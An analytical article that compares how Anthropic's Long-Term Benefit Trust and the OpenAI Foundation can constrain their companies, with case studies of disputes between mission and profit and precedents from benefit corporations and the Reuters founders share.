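When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it expected the trustees to agree to most changes to it. It also described the trust as an experiment and included what it called failsafe provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained directors, because Anthropic expected the design to need less correction later and the stakes to be higher.

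The figures are less certain than the principle. An automated fact-check on the Longterm Wiki site puts the threshold before November 2025 at 75 percent of the voting power, excluding the trust's own stock and non-voting preferred stock. It also describes an alternative route through majorities of the founders' and preferred investors' shares. A language model wrote the check, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the company's description.

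By October 2026, loops had found no provision in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. Loops concluded that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

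The rules changed again when the company went public. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees vote through their Class E shares, which, according to Popular AI, give them a say on specified protections. Stokel-Walker thinks the structure is very hard to change because several parties must agree. His account and Mowshowitz's are broadly consistent, since neither the founders nor the investors can end the trust alone.

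Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share disappears, and in Mowshowitz's view the trust then runs the company. At that point, according to Reuters, the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. Seven directors, for example, might split into groups of two, two and three. One group will be up for election each year, so a hostile buyer who won every contest would need two annual meetings to replace a majority. This arrangement makes boards less responsive to stockholders, which is why large American companies have mostly abandoned it and presumably why Anthropic wants it.

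A buyer would gain little from that as long as the trust chose most of the directors. The staggered terms would matter most if the trust were gone too. Anthropic has planned for this, and writes in the prospectus that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the Class T share passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That duty is only weakly enforceable under the Delaware statute, so it would be a weak substitute for five trustees.

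Outsiders can read only some of these rules. The certificate of incorporation is a public record, and the prospectus summarises the voting rights. In early October the trust agreement was not public, nor was a separate voting agreement to which the trust seems to be a party. Loops thought that the voting agreement might bind the trust to appoint directors in particular ways. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report published four days before the prospectus, described a trust with enormous influence and undisclosed terms. It said the trust could block important decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the company's denial that trustees have any say in management, unless it meant that the trust could block decisions through directors or withhold consent to a change in the Class T share.

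### Could the trust be powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong well before the listing, argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, that outsiders don't know on what terms, and that Anthropic has never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. On this argument, a company that cites the trust as a reason to believe it will put safety above profit should publish the agreement.

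A trust has to act against people with enormous sums at stake, which is difficult, and the essay suggests that even well-meaning drafters could easily leave it too weak in practice. It adds that OpenAI's boardroom crisis showed how far actual power in an AI company can differ from power on paper.

The trust's designers, Morley and colleagues, describe the Class T stock as its foundation because a right to elect directors takes effect without anyone having to go to court. They also answered the courts' old objection to purpose trusts by letting the company, and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, sue the trustees. This fixes the legal problem, but it oddly relies on the people the trust exists to restrain to enforce it. Stockholders would have an obvious reason to sue trustees for being too strict, but hardly any reason to sue them for being too lax.

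Anthropic answers that its commitment is sincere and its structure experimental. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that when trading opened in November, Dario Amodei spoke of "an obsession with safety and public benefit" that went back to the company's start. Bernanke called the governance structure unique when he joined as a trustee. Neither remark addresses what happens when the trustees and the stockholders disagree.

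Lawyers with no stake in the design take a middle position on it. Frazier calls it one of the most interesting governance experiments he has seen. Gadinis thinks the trust can hold the company to its mission "up to a point", in Ortutay's paraphrase, because trustees who dislike a decision must go to the trouble of replacing directors. He expects the listing to help, since a public company has to answer questions from investors and regulators, and he thinks this incentive could be as powerful as the trust.

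The essay's criticism that Anthropic's trust is powerless is now partly out of date. When the essay appeared, the natural fear was that Amazon, Google and the venture investors would abolish the trust if it got in their way. The prospectus shows that they now have no votes, or too few, and that the founders and staff are the ones who can override the trust. The trustees are therefore well placed to help the founders resist investors, but much less well placed to resist founders whom the employees support.

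### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's arrangement is simpler because only one body elects directors. Under the settlement that ended its restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company. This power does not depend on the size of its stake, which was 26 percent, so OpenAI can sell more shares without weakening it. Like Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation's directors choose their own successors.

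The two attorneys general attached conditions to that power. The California memorandum lets the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, demand changes to the company's safety procedures. The committee can even halt the release of a model that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware's conditions bar the committee's chair from the company's board but let the chair observe its meetings. They also gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who do not also serve on the company's board. Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of significant governance changes.

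The Foundation appointed the second of those directors, Paul Christiano, in September 2026, about a month before the year was up. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's trust, so he has now served on the mission bodies of both companies. The other director who sits only on the Foundation's board is the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning.

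Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals. But she worries about the directors who serve on both boards, for whom "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees do not face that temptation in the same form. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $852 billion, the Foundation's 26 percent stake is worth about $220 billion, so a delay that cut the company's value by one percent would cost the Foundation around $2.2 billion. The Foundation would have that much less to spend on its causes, though its directors would not lose the money themselves.

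| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Mission body | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| Who chooses its members | The trustees | The Foundation's directors |
| Its stake in the company | None | 26 percent |
| Company directors it can choose alone | Three of seven | All |
| Power to halt a release directly | None | Yes, through its safety committee |
| Company directors' duty on safety | Balance mission, stockholders and others affected | Consider only the mission |
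| Who can override it | Founders and employees together | Nobody inside the company |

Management normally decides what OpenAI releases. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for models that could cause severe harm, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough. The Safety and Security Committee can therefore only interrupt a decision that the chief executive has made or is about to make, and only if it finds out in time.

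### A disputed release at Anthropic

Suppose that Anthropic has a new model worth several billion dollars a year, and that some directors want six more months of testing after seeing evidence that it could help someone build a biological weapon. Dario Amodei disagrees and means to release it next week. (Nothing suggests that he would; the point is to see what the rules allow.)

Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly leaves such a decision to the board. By default, management makes it unless the board takes it up. The trust appointed both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They could examine the evidence and urge a delay, but unlike OpenAI's committee, theirs is not known to have the power to stop a release by itself, so the whole board would have to vote.

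If the three directors the trust chose on its own favour the delay and the three the founders elected oppose it, the outcome depends on the seventh seat.

| Seventh director | Vote on the delay | Immediate result | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the delay | 4 to 3 | The board orders the delay | Founders and employees, by overruling the trust |
| Against it | 3 to 4 | Release goes ahead | Trustees, if the nominating committee lets them replace the director |
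| Seat vacant | 3 to 3 | The motion fails and release goes ahead | Trustees and committee, by agreeing on a new director |

If the board votes for the delay and Amodei still refuses, the same four directors can dismiss him as chief executive. They cannot remove him from the board, because his seat depends on the general vote, in which the founders hold 50.1 percent. He would remain a director and keep voting against them.

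The founders would have no quick legal remedy. They could not remove the trust's three directors, and removing the seventh would need the trust's agreement. To overrule the trust, they would have to win a vote with the employees' support, which at a listed company usually takes weeks of notices and filings. The employees could act much faster by threatening to resign, as OpenAI's did in 2023, when the directors gave in even though their legal position was sound. Anthropic's staff may be more sympathetic to a delay on safety grounds, since many joined for the mission, but most of them also own stock whose price would fall.

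If the seventh director sides with Amodei, the trustees can do little. They could replace any of the three directors they chose who wavered, so they can always count on three votes, but to gain a fourth they would need the consent of a committee on which Daniela Amodei sits. Leaving the seventh seat empty also helps the chief executive, because a tied vote leaves his decision standing, even without the casting vote he had before the listing. The trustees' main opportunity comes earlier, when they and the committee agree on who should fill the seat.

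Disagreement among the founders could still change this. If they split evenly, their votes would follow those of the Class A holders, most of whom would probably want the model on sale. A founder who sympathised with the trustees would do better to argue privately with the others than to break up their majority.

### The same dispute at OpenAI

If Altman approved a model that meets OpenAI's thresholds and some directors wanted to hold it back, they could ask the company's board to order a delay, as at Anthropic. The law helps them more at OpenAI, because directors there are not allowed to consider lost revenue when deciding a safety question. The Safety and Security Committee could also halt the release without the board's approval, even though the model meets the thresholds.

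If Altman refused to comply with the committee's halt, someone inside the company would have to carry it out over his objection, because the committee has no staff with access to the servers. The company's directors could then order him to comply and dismiss him if he still refused. If they declined, the Foundation could replace them with directors who would enforce the halt.

The weak point in that sequence is the overlap between the boards. Many of the Foundation directors who would vote on replacing the company's board also sit on it, and Altman is a Foundation director too. Directors who had just backed him would be voting on their own removal. Kolter and Christiano do not have that conflict, but their two votes would not be enough. The committee's order is therefore strongest on the first day, when it takes effect without anyone else's approval, and weakens with each further step needed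 to enforce it.

OpenAI's investors could not vote to reverse the halt, because they elect nobody. They could refuse to put in more money, and employees could threaten to leave. Both tactics worked in 2023. A majority of the Foundation's directors could try to undo the halt by changing who sits on the committee. That would be risky, because the committee's powers come from an agreement with California, and an attorney general could go to court if the Foundation made the committee ineffective. No public official has that role at Anthropic.

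## What have the companies done when mission and money conflicted?

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power when it dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. No other body responsible for protecting a frontier AI developer's mission is known to have dismissed a chief executive. Other conflicts between mission and money ended without directors or trustees visibly overruling anyone, so they are harder to interpret.

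For each conflict, one can ask what the mission seemed to require, what that would have cost, who had the formal power to insist on it, whether they used that power, what happened, and what else could explain the outcome. Whether they used the power matters most, because an ordinary corporation might also have made any decision its chief executive already wanted.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

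The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit announced on 17 November 2023 that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, they regarded this as a threat to OpenAI's mission. They were not refusing a particular contract or product, so it is hard to say how much money was at stake. The consequences became clear over the following days, when nearly all the employees threatened to leave and, as Reuters reported at the time, investors considered suing the board.

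OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss Altman. Investors had no vote that could reverse the decision, and no court intervened. Altman returned because the directors could not run a company whose staff had threatened to leave with him, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety, though people still dispute exactly what happened. If the review is right, the crisis was not the simple fight between safety and profit that many outsiders took it for. It still matters for governance, because part-time directors depend on the chief executive and his staff for most of what they know about a model's dangers, and directors who cannot trust him cannot judge safety either.

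This is the clearest case of a mission body using its power, and also of that power failing. The power differed from an ordinary board's because nobody on the mission body answered to investors.

Caputo concludes that authority at the top is not enough without protected staff below. Under OpenAI's safety policy at the time, the chief executive appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, and the policy listed no protection against their removal. The board relied on this group for its information. If the staff who tested models found a risk and the group decided it was not a real problem, the group could recommend doing nothing.

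Caputo proposes giving AI developers' safety groups some of the protections that independent government agencies have. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, the president cannot remove them without cause, and Congress does not control their budget. An AI developer could similarly let the board approve appointments to its safety groups, protect the members from dismissal and pay them from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. Caputo accepts that this would slow the company down. The proposal would give directors better information, but a staff revolt, not a lack of information, defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023 after they had made their decision.

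### Computing power for safety research

In July 2023, a few months before the crisis, OpenAI made an unusually measurable promise. It said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Chips were scarce, so any that the team used could not be used to build and run products. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI broke up the team. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything like the promised share.

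The nonprofit's directors controlled the company and could have ordered it to keep the promise, but there is no public sign that they did. By then the board had new members, who seemed to Caputo less worried about catastrophic harm. Caputo wrote in October 2024 that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the original board was replaced.

OpenAI was short of computing power for every purpose, and competitors were recruiting its researchers, which could explain part of this. Still, the company had chosen the figure itself, and anyone with access to its internal accounts could have checked it. Management made the decision, and the body with authority over management apparently let it stand.

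### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

The best-documented conflict between mission and money at Anthropic concerns military use of Claude. Most of the facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) are undisputed.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for defence customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

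Anthropic kept the limits because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and because it argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. It also told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

The agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter, a small sum for Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion by Mowshowitz's account. The penalty for refusing was much larger. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created for adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from everyone who worked with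 the department. Anthropic later estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He already knew of the threat, so he was choosing to risk money for a stated principle. But he kept negotiating, and on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, the Pentagon official he was negotiating with wrote that the two were "very close". The official also said in a declaration that Anthropic had been willing in December to consider exceptions to one of its two limits if the military telephoned for permission.

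The board could have made this decision itself. Amodei conducted the negotiations, and Anthropic's head of policy joined him at the February meeting. The court's statement of undisputed facts includes no board vote and no intervention by the trustees. Either may still have happened, because the case concerned the government's conduct and the judge had no reason to describe Anthropic's internal deliberations. But the trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until 14 April, about seven weeks after the refusal, so the trustees could not have forced the refusal through their appointees even if Amodei had wanted to sign.

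The government carried out its threat within a day of the refusal. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

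The courts have disagreed. The district judge blocked the measures in March and ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that military operations might fail if a heavily restricted model shut down unexpectedly. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree.

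Amodei's convictions explain the refusal at least as well as the corporate form does. In January he had published an essay calling for firm limits on these uses. The refusal may also have won Anthropic respect among the people it wants to hire. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court in a joint brief that the government's measures would discourage open debate about AI's dangers.

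This case mainly shows a leader's choice, though the corporate form may have helped him. Investors elected only one director and could not have overturned the decision, and the PBC duty would have protected the board if a stockholder had sued over the lost revenue. Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes, could have made the same refusal in an ordinary corporation.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

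Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI, also a PBC, announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. The announcement apparently included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was attacking a competitor that had just taken his customer, and he may have known little about the final terms. OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon over safety constraints, so it cannot have treated the matter as purely commercial.

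Both companies were public benefit corporations (PBCs) in February 2026, but they made opposite decisions. PBC status therefore does not explain what either did, which fits Anthropic's view that the status is not enough by itself. If governance explains the difference, it must be the governance bodies above the two boards.

Ofer Eldar, a law professor at Berkeley, and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School argue that company design matters in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). They distinguish two kinds of for-profit that a body without a profit motive can control. In a "socially oriented" for-profit, running the business is itself supposed to achieve the social purpose, and the controlling body only governs. An "income-generating" for-profit competes like any other business, and its profits pay for charitable work. Novo Nordisk,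 IKEA and Carlsberg, which are controlled by foundations, are of the second kind.

On this account, Anthropic belongs to the first type because its trust takes no profits and exists only to elect directors. OpenAI used to belong to it as well. Its profit caps reflected the idea that the business advanced the mission directly, and the nonprofit's main job was to govern the business. Since the 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation can receive distributions and spend them on other causes. It started by committing $25 billion to health programmes, disease research and protection against AI's risks.

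Directors at OpenAI can present a Pentagon contract as an investment whose returns will eventually help its charity to cure diseases. Anthropic has no such charity, so its directors have to defend a controversial contract as consistent with developing AI safely. Eldar and Ørberg think this gives Anthropic less flexibility and may lose it business.

### Beliefs, commercial position and design

The argument is a plausible account of what directors can say in their own defence, but a less convincing explanation of what the two companies did.

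Anthropic's founders chose its form because of their beliefs, which makes it hard to tell whether the form affects what the company does. A company whose leaders care a great deal about the misuse of AI will probably both adopt a trust and refuse certain contracts, even if the trust has no effect on the refusal. To isolate the trust's effect, one would need a company with a trust whose chief executive wanted to sign such contracts, or a company without a trust whose chief executive was like Amodei, and neither comparison exists.

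Google is a partial test of whether corporate form matters. It has no charitable parent, so its directors did not have to justify revenue by a charitable mission, and in 2026 it agreed to let the military use its models for almost any purpose. Wanting the business is therefore enough to explain why a company accepts such contracts. Only Anthropic's refusal needs further explanation, and a single refusal cannot show whether the founders or the corporate form caused it.

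The need for capital doesn't distinguish the two companies either. Eldar and Ørberg point out that OpenAI was moving towards a stock market listing at a possible value of $1 trillion, which gave it a reason to concentrate on profit. But Anthropic was also heading for a listing and had enormous computing commitments to pay for. The order of events did differ. When OpenAI announced its deal, it had just seen what happened to a company that refused, and the Pentagon needed a new supplier. OpenAI therefore faced both a bigger threat and a bigger opportunity than Anthropic had when the talks began.

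OpenAI's duty to consider only the mission on safety and security questions also weakens the design argument. If a contract for military AI counts as such a question, which it may not, OpenAI signed it under a stricter duty than Anthropic's directors have. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that opposed OpenAI's conversion, regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover other decisions where commerce and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

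In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* announced a plan for the company to commit 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic went public a month later at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make the first 5 percent worth $75 billion. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

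Anthropic's directors could then argue, as OpenAI's can, that a lucrative contract raises the value of shares set aside for the public. The parallel is not exact, because the fund would be a wholly owned subsidiary that would not elect directors, and the trustees would still have no financial stake. But if Eldar and Ørberg are right about how such arguments work, Anthropic should become somewhat more willing to accept the kind of contract it refused in February. If the same founders keep refusing such contracts, that would be evidence that their beliefs explain the refusals.

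### The limited release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026, during the dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not put it on general sale. Mythos was good at finding security flaws in software, which helps both people who repair the flaws and people who exploit them. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several government agencies, then gave selected organisations access for defensive work. It opened the model to the public, with safeguards, in early June, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

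Caution served the mission here, and Anthropic gave up about nine weeks of general sales. It also spent money helping national security customers secure critical software, without charging them.

The trustees reportedly advised on the limited release. This is one of the few reports of the trust taking part in a product decision, though it could only advise. Nothing suggests that management wanted an immediate general release and gave way to the trustees. They may have changed the decision or endorsed one that Amodei had already reached.

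Anthropic also had commercial and political reasons to delay. A wave of break-ins using its newest model would have harmed its reputation and invited lawsuits. The limited release also gave officials a reason to work with the company while Hegseth was trying to exclude it. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials had what Anthropic called productive talks about Mythos, and around the same time the National Security Agency and NASA began to use it. An ordinary board could have justified a nine-week delay on these grounds without mentioning the public benefit. So although the case is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to wait, it is weak evidence that the trust made them do so.

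### Promises to slow down

A decision to stop competing at the frontier would be much more expensive. Both companies have discussed when they would slow down, but neither has bound itself to do so.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI's leaders included this promise because they feared a late race with no time for safety precautions. Not For Private Gain counts the charter's survival among the gains from the restructuring, because the attorneys general made the PBC adopt the charter as its principles for pursuing its mission. But the coalition points out that the promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's own leaders would judge whether a rival was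 close enough and careful enough to trigger the promise.

According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. In the prospectus, Anthropic also describes using AI to build better AI as central to its business plan, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the dangers and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company.

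The argument for making a slowdown conditional is serious. A careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead, which would leave the public no safer. But every developer can make this argument at the same time, and then all of them continue while each sincerely says it would prefer to stop. A conditional promise also requires little of a company until others act, so a company with no real commitment to slowing down could make it just as easily.

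Both companies' boards have the authority to order a slowdown, but neither is known to have used it. As long as the conditions for a slowdown depend on rivals, not ordering one is consistent with what each company has promised.

### Five indicators for OpenAI

In November 2025, the Not For Private Gain coalition published five indicators that outsiders could use to judge, over the following year, whether OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously. The indicators are useful because the coalition chose them before the results were known. The table covers evidence up to early December 2026.

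| Indicator | What the coalition wanted | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual loyalties | Directors on both boards know which role they are acting in, and OpenAI reports how they manage it | Most Foundation directors still sit on both boards | Not shown |
| New nonprofit director | Independent of the company, with relevant expertise | Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, joined in September 2026 | Met |
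| Nonprofit chief executive | Independent, and qualified to oversee safety decisions | Kolter and Christiano have board roles, not this one | Not shown |
| Safety and Security Committee | Full-time staff and outside experts | An expert chair and strong formal powers; its resources are unclear | Partly met |
| Transparency | Prompt disclosure of the Foundation's right to more shares, the committee's powers and the plan for assisting a rival | Officials require a public report each year; the law requires little more | Not shown |

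Christiano's appointment is the strongest result. The attorneys general did not require the new director to know anything about AI safety, so OpenAI did more than their condition required. The appointment also shows that the restructuring's conditions had an effect, since without them the Foundation would have had no deadline to meet.

Outsiders can hardly see what they would need to judge the committee. The coalition argued that part-time directors could not supervise a company of several thousand people without full-time staff of their own. Caputo made a similar point about the old board. The coalition also noted that an unpublished document of September 2024 defines some of the committee's powers. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit lawyer, told Stokel-Walker a year later that it is "really hard to know" how well such companies govern themselves, because the law requires them to disclose so little.

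A lack of evidence that directors keep their two roles separate does not mean they have failed to do so. Outsiders could not tell a director who carefully separates the roles from one who ignores the difference unless a decision publicly brought the two interests into conflict. The coalition would prefer records made at the time, showing that the committee considered only the mission when it reviewed a model. Companies tend to keep such records private, though the attorneys general can ask for more than the public can.

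The first indicator matters most, because directors loyal first to the company could use the Foundation's power mainly to protect themselves from investors. The coalition cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit partly to fend off a takeover by Musk. Management may therefore have had its own reasons to want nonprofit control, even before the officials insisted on it.

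Investors do have one way to push back. Stockholders with two-thirds of the votes can remove directors of the PBC, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. While the Foundation holds 26 percent of the shares and opposes the removal, the others would need about 90 percent of the remaining votes:

66.7 ÷ 74 ≈ 0.90.

If new share sales reduced the Foundation's holding to 20 percent, investors would need about 83 percent of the remaining shares to remove a director without the Foundation's support. They could remove a director for siding with the mission, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

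The Foundation's right to more shares may be a stronger influence than any threat of removal. The Foundation receives them only if OpenAI's share price rises tenfold within fifteen years, or about 16.6 percent a year. Not For Private Gain worries that this rewards speed when caution would be better for the public, and that it could bias the committee when it decides whether to halt a release. The size of the extra stake had not been disclosed when the coalition wrote, so outsiders could not tell how large the incentive was.

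## Have benefit corporations and mission trusts held elsewhere?

Anthropic's trust is three years old, and the OpenAI Foundation has had its present powers for just over a year. Other industries have used the same devices for much longer. By late 2015 thirty American states had passed some kind of benefit corporation law. The news agency Reuters has had a special protective share since 1984, and a foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg since the 1880s. How each device fared depended largely on who chose the people guarding the mission, who paid them, who could go to court, and whether anyone used the power it gave them.

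### The reports that benefit corporations owe

The easiest duty to check is the yearly report, which the model statute requires benefit corporations to post on their websites. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, checked how many companies did so.

Murray chose Virginia, New York, California and Hawaii because their benefit corporation laws were old enough and their records of when companies formed were freely available. In those states, 123 benefit corporations had formed by the end of 2012, and 100 were still active in July 2014. Murray searched every page of the websites of 76 companies and wrote to the other 24. He sent all the messages within a week so that managers would not hear of the study from one another and quickly write a report. Two companies replied that they had no report, and the other 22 never answered.

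Eight of the 100 companies had a report, while Murray had expected 30 to 60. Leaving out the 22 silent companies raises the share with a report only to about 10 percent.

Companies may have failed to report for several reasons. They were small, some perhaps dormant, and one manager seemed to believe that a company without revenue was exempt. Most of the states had set no specific penalty. Customers cannot sue even if a company admits that it broke the law, and few stockholders in a tiny company would pay a lawyer to get a report. Murray thought compliance was already rising by the time the study came out, partly because people in the field had heard about it.

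Lack of money does not explain why xAI, with billions of dollars in the bank, reportedly failed to deliver its report a decade later. Nobody can repeat Murray's count for Delaware companies, because Delaware lets them send the statement only to stockholders. B Lab, which had campaigned for the form, told Murray in 2013 that Delaware's reporting rules were weaker than it wanted.

### Venture capital and the benefit corporation

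Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, studied every Delaware public benefit corporation that received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019. The 295 they found had raised more than $2.5 billion, an average of roughly $8.5 million each. The money came largely from ordinary venture capital firms seeking a profit. The investments came at about the same stages as in other start-ups, though the rounds were slightly smaller.

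Critics of the form suspect "purpose washing", in which a company adopts a social purpose for publicity and carries on as before. Consistent with that suspicion, PBCs that sold to consumers, the people most likely to reward a good reputation, raised more on average than other PBCs. But consumer companies may also attract founders who sincerely care about how people make and sell things, and the investment figures fit either explanation. Dorff and colleagues concluded that investors treated PBC status as a secondary consideration and tolerated the wider purpose as long as they could see a profit motive.

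They also expected investment in PBCs to stay mostly with small, young companies for some time, partly because no court had explained the directors' duties. Investment in Anthropic and OpenAI has since proved that forecast wrong. The 295 companies together raised about a ninth of the $22.5 billion that SoftBank paid OpenAI in a single instalment in December 2025. The studies of ordinary PBCs therefore describe investors who were risking a few million dollars at a time and had little reason to argue over the legal form.

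The missing court ruling came in July 2026, in the MPower case. According to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026), the judge added that other provisions, including one in MPower's charter, would probably have protected the directors even if MPower had been an ordinary corporation.

### Veeva, Lemonade, Warby Parker and Etsy

The number of listed PBCs rose from one to three in July 2020, when the insurer Lemonade and another company went public, according to the law firm Morrison & Foerster. Warby Parker, which sells glasses, followed in 2021. Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, listed in 2013 with an ordinary structure and converted to a PBC in 2021, according to Ortutay.

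The growth then slowed. Weil's 2026 count was only slightly higher than the nineteen Dammann found at the end of 2023, even though it included companies that had only planned a listing.

Veeva, Lemonade and Warby Parker have all remained benefit corporations, but their missions conflict little with making money. Veeva's stated benefit is to make its customers' industries more productive and to create good jobs, which a successful software company would do anyway. Lemonade gives unclaimed premiums to charities that its customers choose, and Warby Parker gives away glasses for those it sells. Both practices are also good advertising. There is no public record of a stockholder suing any of the three over its mission. Stockholders elect the directors at all three, so no one outside the ordinary chain of control is responsible for protecting the mission.

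Defenders of the benefit corporation say its value lies in how directors make decisions. *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that directors who take the balancing duty seriously will weigh all the costs and benefits of a decision, including those that don't appear in the company's accounts. That may be true of some boards, but outsiders have no good way to check. Dammann advised regulators to hold back while practice develops.

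The blog post *Bcorps B Boomin*, which is enthusiastic about benefit corporations, concedes that the listed ones as a group have not beaten the S&P 500. Adopting the form also does not make up for a lack of money. The founder of AppHarvest, an indoor farming company that listed as a PBC in 2021, told the FT Moral Money Forum for its report *Stakeholders Incorporated* that a company had to show "true signals" of its intentions and that its choice of legal form was one of them, but AppHarvest went bankrupt two years after listing.

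Etsy's decision to let its B Corp certification lapse in 2017 is the best-known retreat. It had never become a PBC. B Lab expects certified companies to adopt a benefit form where the law offers one, so Etsy would have had to ask its stockholders to approve a conversion to stay certified. By the time the certification lapsed, investors were attacking the company's costs and the board had replaced the chief executive. But Morrison & Foerster attribute the decision to "a variety of reasons", so investor pressure was probably not the only one.

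B Lab could withdraw Etsy's certification but could not vote, sue or appoint a director, so nobody inside the company was there to defend it. PBC status is somewhat better protected, because dropping it requires a stockholder vote. But in 2020, when Delaware made dropping it easier, the law professors Fisch and Solomon questioned whether the form's benefits could survive in a listed company.

### The Reuters founders share

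Reuters is the closest precedent for Anthropic's special share. In 1941 the British newspapers that owned the agency agreed on what are now called the Trust Principles. These required Reuters to keep its integrity, independence and freedom from bias, and never to pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction.

When Reuters prepared to sell shares to the public in 1984, its owners wanted its principles to outlast them. They created a single founders share and gave it to a separate company run by trustees, most of them eminent people from outside the business. The trustees could use the share to outvote everyone else if anyone tried to take control of Reuters. Reuters' rules also barred any stockholder from holding 15 percent or more.

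The Reuters trust was tested in 2007, when the Canadian information company Thomson offered to buy Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53 percent of the combined business, which would plainly give a single interest control. The trustees had the votes to prevent this.

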